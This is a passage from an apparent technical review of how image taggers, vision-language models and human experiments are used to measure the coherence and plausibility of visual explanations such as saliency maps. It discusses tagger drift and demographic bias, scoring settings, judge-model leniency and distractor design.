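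Amazon's gender tagging almost reversed between 2018 and 2021. In 2018 it gave mostly masculine words to 23% of the men and mostly feminine words to 87% of the women. By 2021 the figures were 82% and 43%. Researchers who tagged their summaries in one year and their random comparison sets in the other could have found a difference that came entirely from the update to the tagger.

### Pictures of people

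The 2018 study included six classes of clothing, and several of their summaries showed faces, so a tagger's errors about people could have directly affected its results. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues carried out the October 2018 audit, reported in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (2019). Everyone in the portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression, which makes some false tags easy to spot. For three women whose tags the paper lists, Microsoft returned "necktie" each time and Imagga returned "beard" twice.

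Imagga gave mostly feminine words to just one of the 307 women. Based on the published precision and recall, it gave mostly masculine words to about 180 of them and to nearly all the men. It also tagged 98% of the people with words about their looks, such as "attractive" and "handsome", and did so more for women. Clarifai gave the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Clarifai and IBM were less likely to use correct gender words for Black people than for Asian people, the comparison group.

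Berg found a racial gap in how often the services returned any tag related to religion for photographs of Christians.

| Service | White Christians (79 photographs) | Black Christians (96 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 73% | 27% |
| Google | 68% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 58% | 21% |

The photographs came from web searches and were not matched for setting. All three services did worse on charismatic worship than on rituals in traditional European churches, which may explain part of the gap. But Berg reports that they often failed on photographs of Black worshippers even when there were plenty of clues in the building.

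### Cropped and blurred pictures

Tagging only the highlighted parts would fix a basic flaw of the 2018 test, but taggers can be badly wrong about altered pictures. In an early example, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reports that the service returned "biology" for a picture with noise in 10% of its pixels, "ecosystem" for one with 15% and "bird" for one with 20%.

*CURE-OR* (2018) describes a much larger test, in which Amazon's and Microsoft's services each processed 230,000 images of household objects under conditions such as blur, noise, poor exposure and a dirty lens. Blur was among the hardest conditions. The researchers limited the test to 23 objects that the services recognised well in clean photographs, so performance on a typical object could be worse. A follow-up, *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions* (2019), found that the camera and the viewing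 angle also affected recognition. None of these tests used cut-outs from saliency maps, but their results are a good reason to test a tagger on such cut-outs before relying on it.

Taggers also usually return tags for images that show nothing recognizable. When Cummaudo and colleagues uploaded a single white pixel, one service returned tags including "microwave oven", "text" and "sky", with confidences from 51% to 95%. If a photograph is greyed out except for a small patch, the grey area might likewise produce tags. Researchers could check for this by submitting the same grey canvas without the patch and seeing which tags come back.

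Another option is to tag the whole photograph and then choose the tag that fits the region. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) does this to name unfamiliar objects. A tagger proposes names for everything in the photograph, and a second model scores how well each name matches the region inside a mask. This avoids strange-looking crops, but it can't name anything the tagger missed.

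### Open taggers with fixed versions

That method used Recognize Anything, a free tagger that researchers can download. Its makers trained it to predict tags that software had extracted from image captions, so they didn't have to label images by hand. According to *Recognize Anything* (2023), users can also give it categories that were absent from its training. *Empowering NPC Dialogue with Environmental Context Using LLMs and Panoramic Images* (2026) describes running a later version, RAM++, on scenes from a video game. The tagger is sensitive to the shape of its input, so the developers split each panorama into four ordinary views like those it was trained on.

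RAM++ is useful for measurement mainly because its settings are open to inspection. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) notes that the model has a predefined list of tags and gives a probability for each, and points to a public file of thresholds. The paper's comparison of results still required translating category names from two standard collections into the model's vocabulary.

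A newer tagger, *OTTER* (2025), combines a stable list of categories with an open layer of tags that can grow. Its developers report near-perfect accuracy on the open tags in two benchmarks. This design would suit coherence tests well, because researchers could use the stable list to calculate distances and the open tags to look for unexpected parts.

Saving a copy of a tagger prevents drift, but the copy will keep making the same mistakes. Recognize Anything also learned from captions, which are more likely to mention a bird than its beak, so researchers should test whether it can name small parts in the images they are using. General vision-language models can produce tags too, but they have their own problems.

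### How settings change a coherence score

Even an error-free tagger can give very different Jaccard distances depending on its settings. A small vocabulary makes pictures look alike. If the only available tag is "bird", the distance between a robin and an eagle is 0, but if the tagger returns only "robin" for one and "eagle" for the other, the distance is 1. In the 2018 audit, Clarifai used 95 different tags for portraits that Amazon described with 32. Distances from two taggers are therefore not comparable, and each tagger needs its own random baseline.

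Most photographs contain more things than the tagger is allowed to list, so two photographs with the same contents can get different tags. Suppose both show the same twelve things and the tagger picks eight for each at random. On average the lists will share 8 × 8/12, or about 5.3 tags, out of 10.7 different ones. The photographs then appear about 0.5 apart although their contents are identical. When a photograph contains few things, the tagger has to include weak guesses to reach the required number of tags. Kubany and colleagues found that Imagga's exact precision on Visual Genome was 0.284 for its top tag but 0.158 for its top five.

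Many taggers drop any tag whose confidence falls below a threshold. A high threshold removes false tags but also some true ones, so similar photographs can end up with different tags. The same threshold can also affect services differently. Cummaudo and colleagues tested three services, which all gave one picture the top tag "food", but with confidences of about 95%, 84% and 41%. A threshold of 50% would have removed that tag from the third service's results.

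Merging synonyms usually reduces the distance between two pictures, as when one is tagged "car" and the other "automobile", but it can also increase it. The lists {street, road, car} and {street, road, tree} share two of four distinct tags, so their distance is 0.5. Merging "street" and "road" leaves one shared tag out of three, which raises the distance to 0.67.

Merging tags by similarity of use is riskier than merging true synonyms. Words that occur in similar sentences get similar scores, and "beak" and "wing" may well be among them. A loose setting could erase the distinction between parts that a visual summary is supposed to show. Some tags may also be missing from the software's vocabulary. Kubany and colleagues' word-similarity program did not recognise 5.6% of Imagga's top-five tags on Visual Genome, or 42.3% of those from the Wolfram service.

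### Random error and shared bias

Errors in the tags have a surprisingly large effect on the distance. Suppose two photographs have identical contents. A tagger returns each correct tag with probability 0.7, independently for each photograph, and never returns a false one. A given tag then appears on both lists with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and on at least one list with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The expected overlap is

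$$\frac{0.49}{0.91} = \frac{0.7}{1.3} \approx 0.54$$

so the photographs appear about 0.46 apart, when the true distance is 0.

The same tagger adds much less to the distance between photographs that really differ, because they are already far apart. If each photograph has eight true tags, the results are roughly as follows.

| True tags in common | True distance | Average measured distance |
|---|---|---|
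| 8 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Random misses make measured differences smaller than the real ones. The true gap between pairs that share all their tags and pairs that share half is 0.67, but the measured gap is only 0.33. Using more photographs makes the averages steadier but doesn't correct this error.

If the tagger misses tags equally often in the summaries and in the random sets, the misses make a difference between them harder to find, so they can't explain why Godi and colleagues found one. But the miss rates may differ. Suppose a summary consists of clear close-ups, for which the tagger returns 90% of the true tags, and the comparison set consists of cluttered photographs, for which it returns 70%. Even if the photographs within each set have identical content, they will appear 0.18 apart in the summary and 0.46 apart in the comparison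 set. The summary would look far more coherent only because its photographs were easier to tag.

Shared bias can create false differences even more directly. The true distance between a portrait of a man, correctly tagged {man, face, portrait}, and one of a woman, correctly tagged {woman, face, portrait}, is 0.5. A tagger that assigns "man" to both, as Imagga often did in 2018, reduces it to 0. If the faces in the "cowboy hat" photographs triggered this error, a summary of faces would seem more coherent than a random set that included hats on their own. Bias can also make similar pictures seem different, for example if the tagger adds "attractive" only to portraits of women.

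### What to record

Researchers who use a tagger should report its name, its exact version and the date of every request. Commercial services may not reveal a version number. Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that these services include one with every response and let users request the model from a particular date. Until they do, researchers should tag all their pictures, including the comparison sets, within as short a period as possible. They can also send the same small set of test pictures at the start and the end to check whether the service changed.

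Researchers should also report the settings, including the confidence threshold, the maximum number of tags, the language and the rules for merging synonyms. They should save the raw output with all confidence values before cleaning it. Others can then recalculate the distances with different thresholds or synonym rules, even after the tagging service has closed.

Finally, people should check a sample of the photographs, marking false tags and listing what the tagger missed. If 70% of 200 checked tags are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more when many of the tags come from the same photographs. The sample should include enough photographs from both the summaries and the random sets to compare their error rates, and the checkers shouldn't know which set a photograph came from.

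## Vision-language models as taggers and raters of explanations

The tagger in the 2018 study could only take a whole photograph and return nouns. A vision-language model also takes written instructions, so researchers can show it a masked picture or a panel of highlighted regions and ask it to name a part, score how well the visible area fits the classifier's label, or score how consistent several regions are. In 2020, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi described groups of images with an automatic captioner, which doesn't take questions.

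Vision-language models usually agree with people moderately well, and sometimes about as well as people agree with each other. But they make errors that people don't, and some of those errors could favour one explanation method over another.

### Naming by similarity

The simplest approach compares images with phrases directly, without written questions. Models such as CLIP turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a dog ends up close to the word "dog". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to name individual neurons inside a classifier. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, crops away the areas that contributed almost nothing, and averages the embeddings of the crops. It then compares this average with the embeddings of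 candidate names using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If no name scores higher than an empty phrase, the neuron stays unnamed.

The candidate list is still a fixed vocabulary, but the researcher writes it and can include words like "beak". Gaps in the list can also be informative. Some neurons that a network used to recognise oxen matched none of the names, and Dreyer and colleagues found that the images activating them showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of these pictures. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the names that the explanation is faithful, because it tested the classifier itself.

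SemanticLens can also measure coherence without any tags. Its clarity score is the average similarity over all pairs of a neuron's $n$ example crops, where $v_i$ is the embedding of crop $i$:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

With this score, unlike the Jaccard distance, a beak can be closer to a head than to a lorry. But readers still can't tell from the score whether the crops are similar because they all show beaks or only because they all show birds.

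A middling clarity score is also ambiguous. If a neuron's examples are 15 bird heads and 15 car wheels, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.2 between them, the clarity is about 0.54. Thirty crops with a similarity of 0.54 for every pair would get the same score. To separate these cases, Dreyer and colleagues split the examples into two clusters and compute 1 minus the similarity between the clusters' summed embeddings. The result is about 0.78 for the heads and wheels, but only about 0.05 for the loosely similar crops. In their user study, this measure did better than an alternative based on how much clarity rises after the split.

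A measure that matches people's impressions may still not reflect what the classifier does. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish, which are similar in meaning but may play different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Scoring a masked picture against its label

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, had a vision-language model rate saliency maps directly. Their system first turns the map into a mask:

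$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy}))}$$

Here $v_{xy}$ is the map's value at a pixel, from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a cut-off and $\alpha$ controls how abrupt the cut-off is. The system multiplies every pixel of the photograph by its mask value, so areas well below the cut-off turn black and areas well above it stay unchanged. The usual coloured heatmap can hide details of the object, and the mask avoids this.

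The settings strongly affect what remains visible. With $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a saliency of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness. If $\beta$ rises to 0.6, the same pixel keeps only 8%.

The vision-language model receives the masked image and the classifier's predicted label. It describes what the image shows, explains how this relates to the label, and gives a score from 0 (random attention) to 5 (perfect attention). To check these scores, Nguyen and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for 200 images, rated the maps themselves and averaged their ratings. The models' scores had a correlation with this average of 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.50 for Gemini-1.5-flash. With ordinary heatmap overlays, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.41, so masking mainly helped Gemini. The researchers also read the models' written answers for the masked images and judged 86% of GPT's and 79% of Gemini's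 acceptable.

The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with each other. This understates how far behind the models were, because an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and so easier to predict. If all four authors took part, a fifth, equally good rater should have a correlation of about 0.80 with their average. But both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so current ones may well do better.

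Gemini's correlation rose to 0.64 with a cut-off of 0.6, and to 0.63 with 0.7. (The paper gives $\alpha$ for the better result as 25 in the text and 15 in the table.) Nguyen and colleagues compared these settings on the same 200 images, so 0.64 is the best of several results and might be lower on new images. A cut-off that suits Grad-CAM may also work poorly for other methods, because their maps can have very different proportions of high and low values. Rewording the instructions had less effect. A shorter version gave a correlation of 0.52 and a longer one 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the original.

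The people and the models both rated plausibility, since they judged whether the visible area made sense for the label. A map that correctly showed the wolf classifier relying on snow would therefore deserve a low score. The system would then file the picture under "misunderstood object", its category for correct predictions with poor maps. That category is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

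Nguyen and colleagues also report that three standard automatic measures had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.35 with the human ratings. These measures are meant to test faithfulness by tracking how the classifier's output changes when parts of the image are removed or restored, so a low correlation with human opinion isn't evidence against them.

In one experiment with a known flaw, the researchers trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some of them on pictures in which every cat had a red dot in the top right corner. For each classifier, they counted how many of 20 pictures led to a wrong prediction by the classifier or a low score from the vision-language model. The absolute correlation between this count and the presence of the dot in the training pictures was 0.70. This is decent evidence that the scores can help find a flaw, although the wrong predictions may have contributed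 to the correlation too. A dot in the corner is also an easy case because it obviously isn't part of a cat. If the shortcut had been a collar, the map would have highlighted the animal's neck and might have scored well.

### Deciding whether a word fits a region

Researchers can also give these models the names and ask whether they fit. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) needed this check because their method finds words for the internal representation of small patches of an image. They gave GPT-5 each picture with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, along with five candidate words. GPT-5 had to decide whether any of the words described something visible in the box, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture.

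The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and found a kappa of 0.68 between their labels and GPT-5's. This is the best evidence so far that a vision-language model can check names for highlighted regions, although the regions came from a grid rather than a saliency method.

The rule for success was generous, because only one of five words had to fit the patch or something elsewhere in the picture. If each word had a 10% chance of fitting by accident, a set of five would succeed 41% of the time. LatentLens found suitable words for 68% of patches, while two older methods did so for 32% and 24%. The ranking is fairly convincing because all three methods had the same advantage, but the 68% doesn't measure the share of patches with a clear name. For saliency maps, a word that describes another part of the picture should count as an error.

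Krojer and colleagues originally wanted GPT-5 to assess whole sentences, which their method can also retrieve. They switched to single words because the sentences distracted GPT-5 and made its answers inconsistent, a problem human annotators didn't have.

Agreement with human raters varies on other tasks. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes automatic scores for explanations that vision-language models write about pictures. For visual fidelity, two experts who rated 100 examples had a kappa of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.51 and 0.49 with the automatic score. For contrastiveness, the automatic score's kappas with the experts were 0.44 and 0.39, much closer to the experts' kappa of 0.46 with each other. The gap was smaller partly because contrastiveness was hard to judge, which lowered the experts' own agreement.

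*OpenVAM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between an automatic score and human ratings for 200 written explanations of what stands out in an image. Two models produced the explanations, and the correlation within each model's explanations was lower, at 0.68 and 0.62. Pooling tends to raise a correlation when one model is clearly better, because the pooled figure also reflects the overall difference between the models. The lower figures are more relevant for picking out the bad explanations from a single method.

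### Scoring a panel for consistency

In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the many regions in a visual summary of a sparse autoencoder feature all show the same thing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which should ideally stand for one concept. For each feature, the researchers made a panel of the seven images that activated it most and marked the active area in red on a copy of each image.

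The model wrote a short description of the marked regions and gave two scores from 1 to 10. The first rated the panel's consistency, with 10 meaning that one clear concept fitted all seven images, 4 or 5 that about half of them shared a concept, and 1 that they had nothing in common. The second rated how completely and tightly the red area covered what the model had described. The red area could therefore score highly on this measure without matching the class the researchers had in mind.

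As safeguards, the instructions told the model to describe the red regions, not the whole image, and did not reveal the class or which autoencoder had produced the panel. The researchers scored 1,056 panels from one collection of photographs and 1,368 from another. Their new type of autoencoder scored higher on average than the standard type in every comparison. On the second collection, its lead in consistency ranged from 0.14 to 0.73 points.

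No person rated any of the panels, so nobody knows how closely the scores match human judgment. The reliability of the scores is almost as uncertain, because the model was supposed to rate each panel only once. The only repeats were two panels that it rated twice by accident, with identical results. The published margins of error cover variation between classes but not between repeated ratings of the same panel. A lead of 0.14 points on this scale could easily come from a quirk in how the model rates panels.

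The same rubric could apply to visual summaries, but it would need a change. A panel of bird heads, wings and tails might currently earn a 10 because every region shows a bird. The model should have to give the most specific name that fits all the regions. As a baseline, it should also score panels of randomly chosen regions from the same class.

### A stick that is no longer a bat

Some errors show up only when researchers compare models and people on several different tasks. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, changed the internal features of an image generator and had annotators compare the pictures before and after. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same pictures and translated instructions. Five of the experiments had three human annotators each, which allows a fair comparison:

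| What the raters judged | Model's agreement with annotators | Annotators' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat had disappeared | 93% | 90% |
| Whether cats or dogs had appeared or disappeared | 87% | 85% |
| Which meaning of an ambiguous word the picture showed | 83% | 87% |
| Whether and where an object had moved | 72% | 74% |
| Whether a baseball bat was still recognisable | 49% | 79% |

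On the first four tasks, the model was practically as good as another annotator, but on the last its ratings differed greatly from the annotators'. Changing certain features often left a plain stick where the bat had been. The annotators no longer recognised 114 of these objects as baseball bats, but the model labelled 53 of those 114 as clear bats. By the annotators' ratings, the change had removed the bat's identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 37.5% by the model's ratings.

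The results were similar when the researchers tried to remove reflections. One annotator marked the reflection as gone in 44 of 85 pictures, but the model did so in only 16. In both experiments, the model reported removals less often than people did. Access to the written prompt and the original picture may have influenced the model, but the annotators had both too.

Mazur and colleagues used generated pictures, not saliency maps, but it seems reasonable to infer that the same error would affect masked photographs, because masks often leave only a fragment of an object visible. If a mask for "baseball bat" leaves a strip of brown wood, people may see a stick while the model gives the map the highest score.

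Models can also fail at much simpler comparisons. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) tinted a picture of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red and asked two vision-language models which of two versions was redder. The models made many mistakes, and their answers sometimes changed when the pictures swapped places, even with a majority vote over three answers. CLIP's similarity to the word "red" didn't follow the true order of redness either, which is a reason not to trust small differences in scores like those from SemanticLens.

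One of the models, Moondream2, had the necessary information internally. When Barbiero and colleagues bypassed its written answers and matched each picture to the nearest of a series of reference pictures, they recovered the order perfectly, so the fault probably lay in how the model turned that information into an answer. Researchers who ask a model to choose the better of two saliency maps should show every pair in both orders and discard any preference that changes between them.

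### Plausible text makes judges more lenient

A rater of explanations often sees text as well as a picture, and the text can affect its verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with a benchmark called JUPE. They showed 14 vision-language models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers then repeated the test with the same answers, adding an explanation in support of each.

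A plain explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Arguments written with 41 deliberate persuasion techniques were no more effective, at 12.5 points. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides most of the problem.

Signal detection theory provides a way to tell whether the judges became worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers or just more willing to say yes. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The two measures are

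$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The first measure, $d'$, captures discrimination. It is 0 if the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, $c$, captures the judge's criterion, and falls as the judge becomes more willing to accept answers of any kind.

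The average rejection rates give the following values:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| $d'$ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| $c$ | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Discrimination ($d'$) barely changed, but the criterion ($c$) moved far towards acceptance. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated both measures separately for each judge. The average shift in $c$ was −0.39, while the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero.

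The judges' verdicts depended on the content of the text. Generic text that didn't support the answer made the judges very slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with generic text.

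The effect differed greatly between models. When judges were given explanations, their rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open-source models and by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations. Instructions to be conservative helped some judges but not others, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowering it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

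Visual marks can make judges even more likely to accept wrong answers. In a further test with 12 judges, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around whatever object the proposed answer named. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% with both an explanation and a box, even though a box around the wrong object is no evidence that the answer is right.

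None of this directly tests the scoring of saliency maps. The judges in JUPE always received a proposed answer, so the study can't isolate the effect of revealing the classifier's prediction, which Nguyen and colleagues did. A bare label is also much less persuasive than a paragraph of reasoning. Still, a model seems more likely to tag an ambiguous patch of grey fur as "wolf" if the prompt has already mentioned wolves.

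Researchers can test for this by giving the model each masked picture twice, once with the predicted label and once with a wrong but plausible one. Suppose the model accepts 80% of the predicted labels but also 60% of the wrong ones. Its $d'$ is then only 0.59, so most of its apparent success comes from a lenient criterion. It is safer to ask the model for a name before showing it any label, and to decide in a separate step whether the name matches.

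### When biased scores still give the right ranking

Researchers often only want to know which of several explanation methods is best. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, point out that a biased rater can still answer this, just as two thermometers that both read too high can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be the average human result for explanation $i$, and $\epsilon(i)$ the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model is certain to put explanations $i$ and $j$ in the human order if

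$$|\epsilon(i) - \epsilon(j)| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|$$

A model's errors can be large without changing the order of the explanations, as long as the errors are similar for each type. In one of the human studies that Kenny and colleagues used, people scored 63.6% on a test after one type of explanation and 61.4% after another. A model that scored 20 points too high on both would preserve the order. If it scored 17 points too high on the first and 20 on the second, its scores would be 80.6% and 81.4%, which reverses the order.

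In the labels from Mazur and colleagues, every comparison kept its direction when the vision-language model replaced the annotators, even the one about baseball bats. But in another of their experiments, the gap between two methods shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

A vision-language model's errors could easily differ between saliency map methods. A dog is easier to recognise when the map leaves most of it visible than when it leaves only an ear. If the vision-language model is more sensitive to this difference than people are, it will favour methods that highlight large areas. Researchers can reduce the risk by adjusting the masks so that every method leaves the same share of the picture visible.

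Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models as stand-ins for participants in adapted versions of five published studies. The explanations in these studies were meant to teach people a rule, help them decide when to rely on a classifier, help experts improve one, persuade people to watch a film, or persuade rejected loan applicants to act on advice. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, ranging from 0.51 for the loan study to 0.76 for the film study.

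These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three items has a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with any given ranking half the time. Exact matches are more informative, since they happen by chance only one time in six. Across the three studies, the models matched the human order exactly in 18 of 42 cases, compared with about 7 expected from guessing. The models clearly did better than chance, but the 42 cases aren't independent, because models from the same company may share errors.

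Kenny and colleagues also found that 100 responses from a model were usually enough to recover 93% of the orderings in its full results, and 300 were enough for 97%. This shows that the models' rankings are fairly reliable, but not that they are valid, because the study compared them with each model's own results, not people's. Nine of the 14 models were commercial services, which can drift as commercial taggers do, and the other five are available to download.

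The study about relying on a classifier is the most relevant to saliency maps, because one of its conditions highlighted the features that had mattered to the classifier. In the main version, people classified records from a table. They did best when they saw similar examples, worse with no help from the classifier, and worst with the highlighted features. Only four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly. In a second version with written biographies, the models were already so accurate without help that the explanations could make little difference.

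The models received the importance of each feature as numbers in text, so they never had to look at a heatmap, work out which part of a photograph it covered, or decide what that part was. Researchers could test these skills by repeating a published experiment on saliency maps and giving the models the same overlays that the human participants saw.

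## Experiments in which people name or recognise what is highlighted

When people name a highlighted region in their own words, the answers are easy to collect but hard to score. Many studies therefore use forced choice, where people pick from a list of possible answers. This makes scoring easy, but accuracy depends heavily on which wrong answers are on the list.

### One word for four patches

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues asked 30 people to name concepts that their method, ACE, had found. ACE cuts 50 photographs of a class into patches of three sizes and groups the patches that produce similar activity inside the classifier. One group might contain tyres from many photographs of police vans.

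Participants first compared four patches from one concept with four random patches from the same class, and they chose the concept patches as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice with one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". It isn't obvious whether these two groups agree. Assuming the other three people each wrote something different, 46% of the pairs of participants gave the same name if the two groups count as disagreeing, and 81% did if they count as agreeing. Merging synonyms doesn't resolve this, because "face" is a more specific answer than "person".

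Vague words are also a problem when people name what is highlighted. In one class, ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, but most people would presumably call all three "sea".

The 56% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't ask people to name hand-labelled concepts, which would have shown how much agreement to expect for ordinary objects and textures. The fifty-person naming task from 2018 lacked a baseline too.

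A concept can be easy to name and still have little to do with the classification. Photographs of police vans usually include asphalt, which is easy to recognise, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that it was unimportant to the classifier, while the lettering "Police" was important. They measured importance with a separate score, which estimates how often the class score would rise if the network's internal activity moved towards the concept. They also tested these scores by removing concepts from 1,000 photographs. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. This is good evidence that the concepts mattered, and it doesn't depend on what people called them.

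### The odd one out

People can also show that they recognise a concept without naming it. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one was conceptually different from the rest. They took the idea from research on topic models, which sort documents by subject. Participants answered 99% of the questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

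Scores this close to 100% can't show whether ACE's concepts are excellent or merely decent. The researchers also don't report how they chose the odd image. People can spot a patch of sky among five tyres at a glance, but to pick out a steering wheel they have to notice what the tyres have in common. ACE may have had an advantage over the hand-labelled concepts because it selects patches that look alike, while things with the same label can look very different.

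*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a version of this experiment for text. Participants had to find the odd one out among four highlighted examples, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers also had people rate the concepts for consistency and clarity. Collecting both measures is useful because people can feel they understand a concept and still fail to recognise it in a new example.

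### Learning a group from ten examples

Some groups of images make sense to people although no everyday word fits them. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, measured this by testing whether people could learn a group from examples. A participant saw ten images from the group and then two new ones, and had to pick the one that belonged with the ten. The group's learnability is the share of correct answers:

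$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[z = h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the whole group and $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ is the ten examples. The new image from the group is $x_0$, and the outsider, or distractor, is $x_1$. A coin toss $z$ (0 or 1) decides which appears first, and $h$ is the participant's guess about $z$. The expression in brackets is 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages this over all the tests, and random guessing would give an average of 0.5.

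Laina and colleagues applied the test to groups of whole photographs, not highlighted regions. The groups came from two systems, SeLa and MoCo, trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa sorts photographs into groups itself, but MoCo only represents each photograph as a list of numbers, so the researchers formed its groups with a standard clustering algorithm. Each system had 3,000 groups.

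To compare these groups with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the researchers calculated the purity of each one:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{X}_c) = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the labels in the group, a measure of how widely they are spread. Purity is 1 if every photograph has the same label. An even split between two labels gives 0.90, and an even split among 32 gives about 0.50.

The researchers tested ten groups from each purity range, with 20 tasks per group and three people per task. In one version the distractor was a random photograph from outside the group. In the other it came from the most similar group, as judged by the average features of the photographs. These are some of the results:

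| Purity | SeLa, random distractor | SeLa, similar distractor | MoCo, random distractor | MoCo, similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People could learn many groups that didn't match any single ImageNet label. They were right about 97% of the time with random distractors on groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, which corresponds to an even mix of roughly 16 to 32 labels. They scored 99.0% on actual ImageNet classes.

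### How distractors set the score

For SeLa's purest groups, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 72.2% when the distractors became similar, although the groups were no less coherent than before. Correcting for guessing makes the drop larger. If people either know the answer or toss a coin, an accuracy of $p$ means that they know the answer in a share $2p - 1$ of the tests, which falls from 97.6% to 44.4%. A measure of agreement between participants, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.98 to 0.37.

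Part of the reason is that SeLa made three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, so the most similar group often shows the same kind of thing. A group that consists entirely of snow leopards is coherent, but people may struggle to tell it apart from another group of snow leopards. In one case, though, people could easily see that one group showed portraits of the animal and another showed its whole body.

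Random distractors test whether people recognise the general subject, and similar ones test whether they notice what sets the group apart from its closest neighbour, so neither score is the true clarity of a group. For a visual summary of robin heads, a wheel from a police van would be too easy to rule out, because people would only have to recognise a bird. A robin's wing would be a much better distractor. Another robin head might be impossible to rule out unless the two summaries differ visibly, such as in the direction the bird is facing.

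### Replacing the examples with a sentence

Laina and colleagues then replaced the ten examples with a short written description, $D_c$, and used the same pairs of new images. They call the share of correct answers describability:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = \mathbb{E}\left[z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\right]$$

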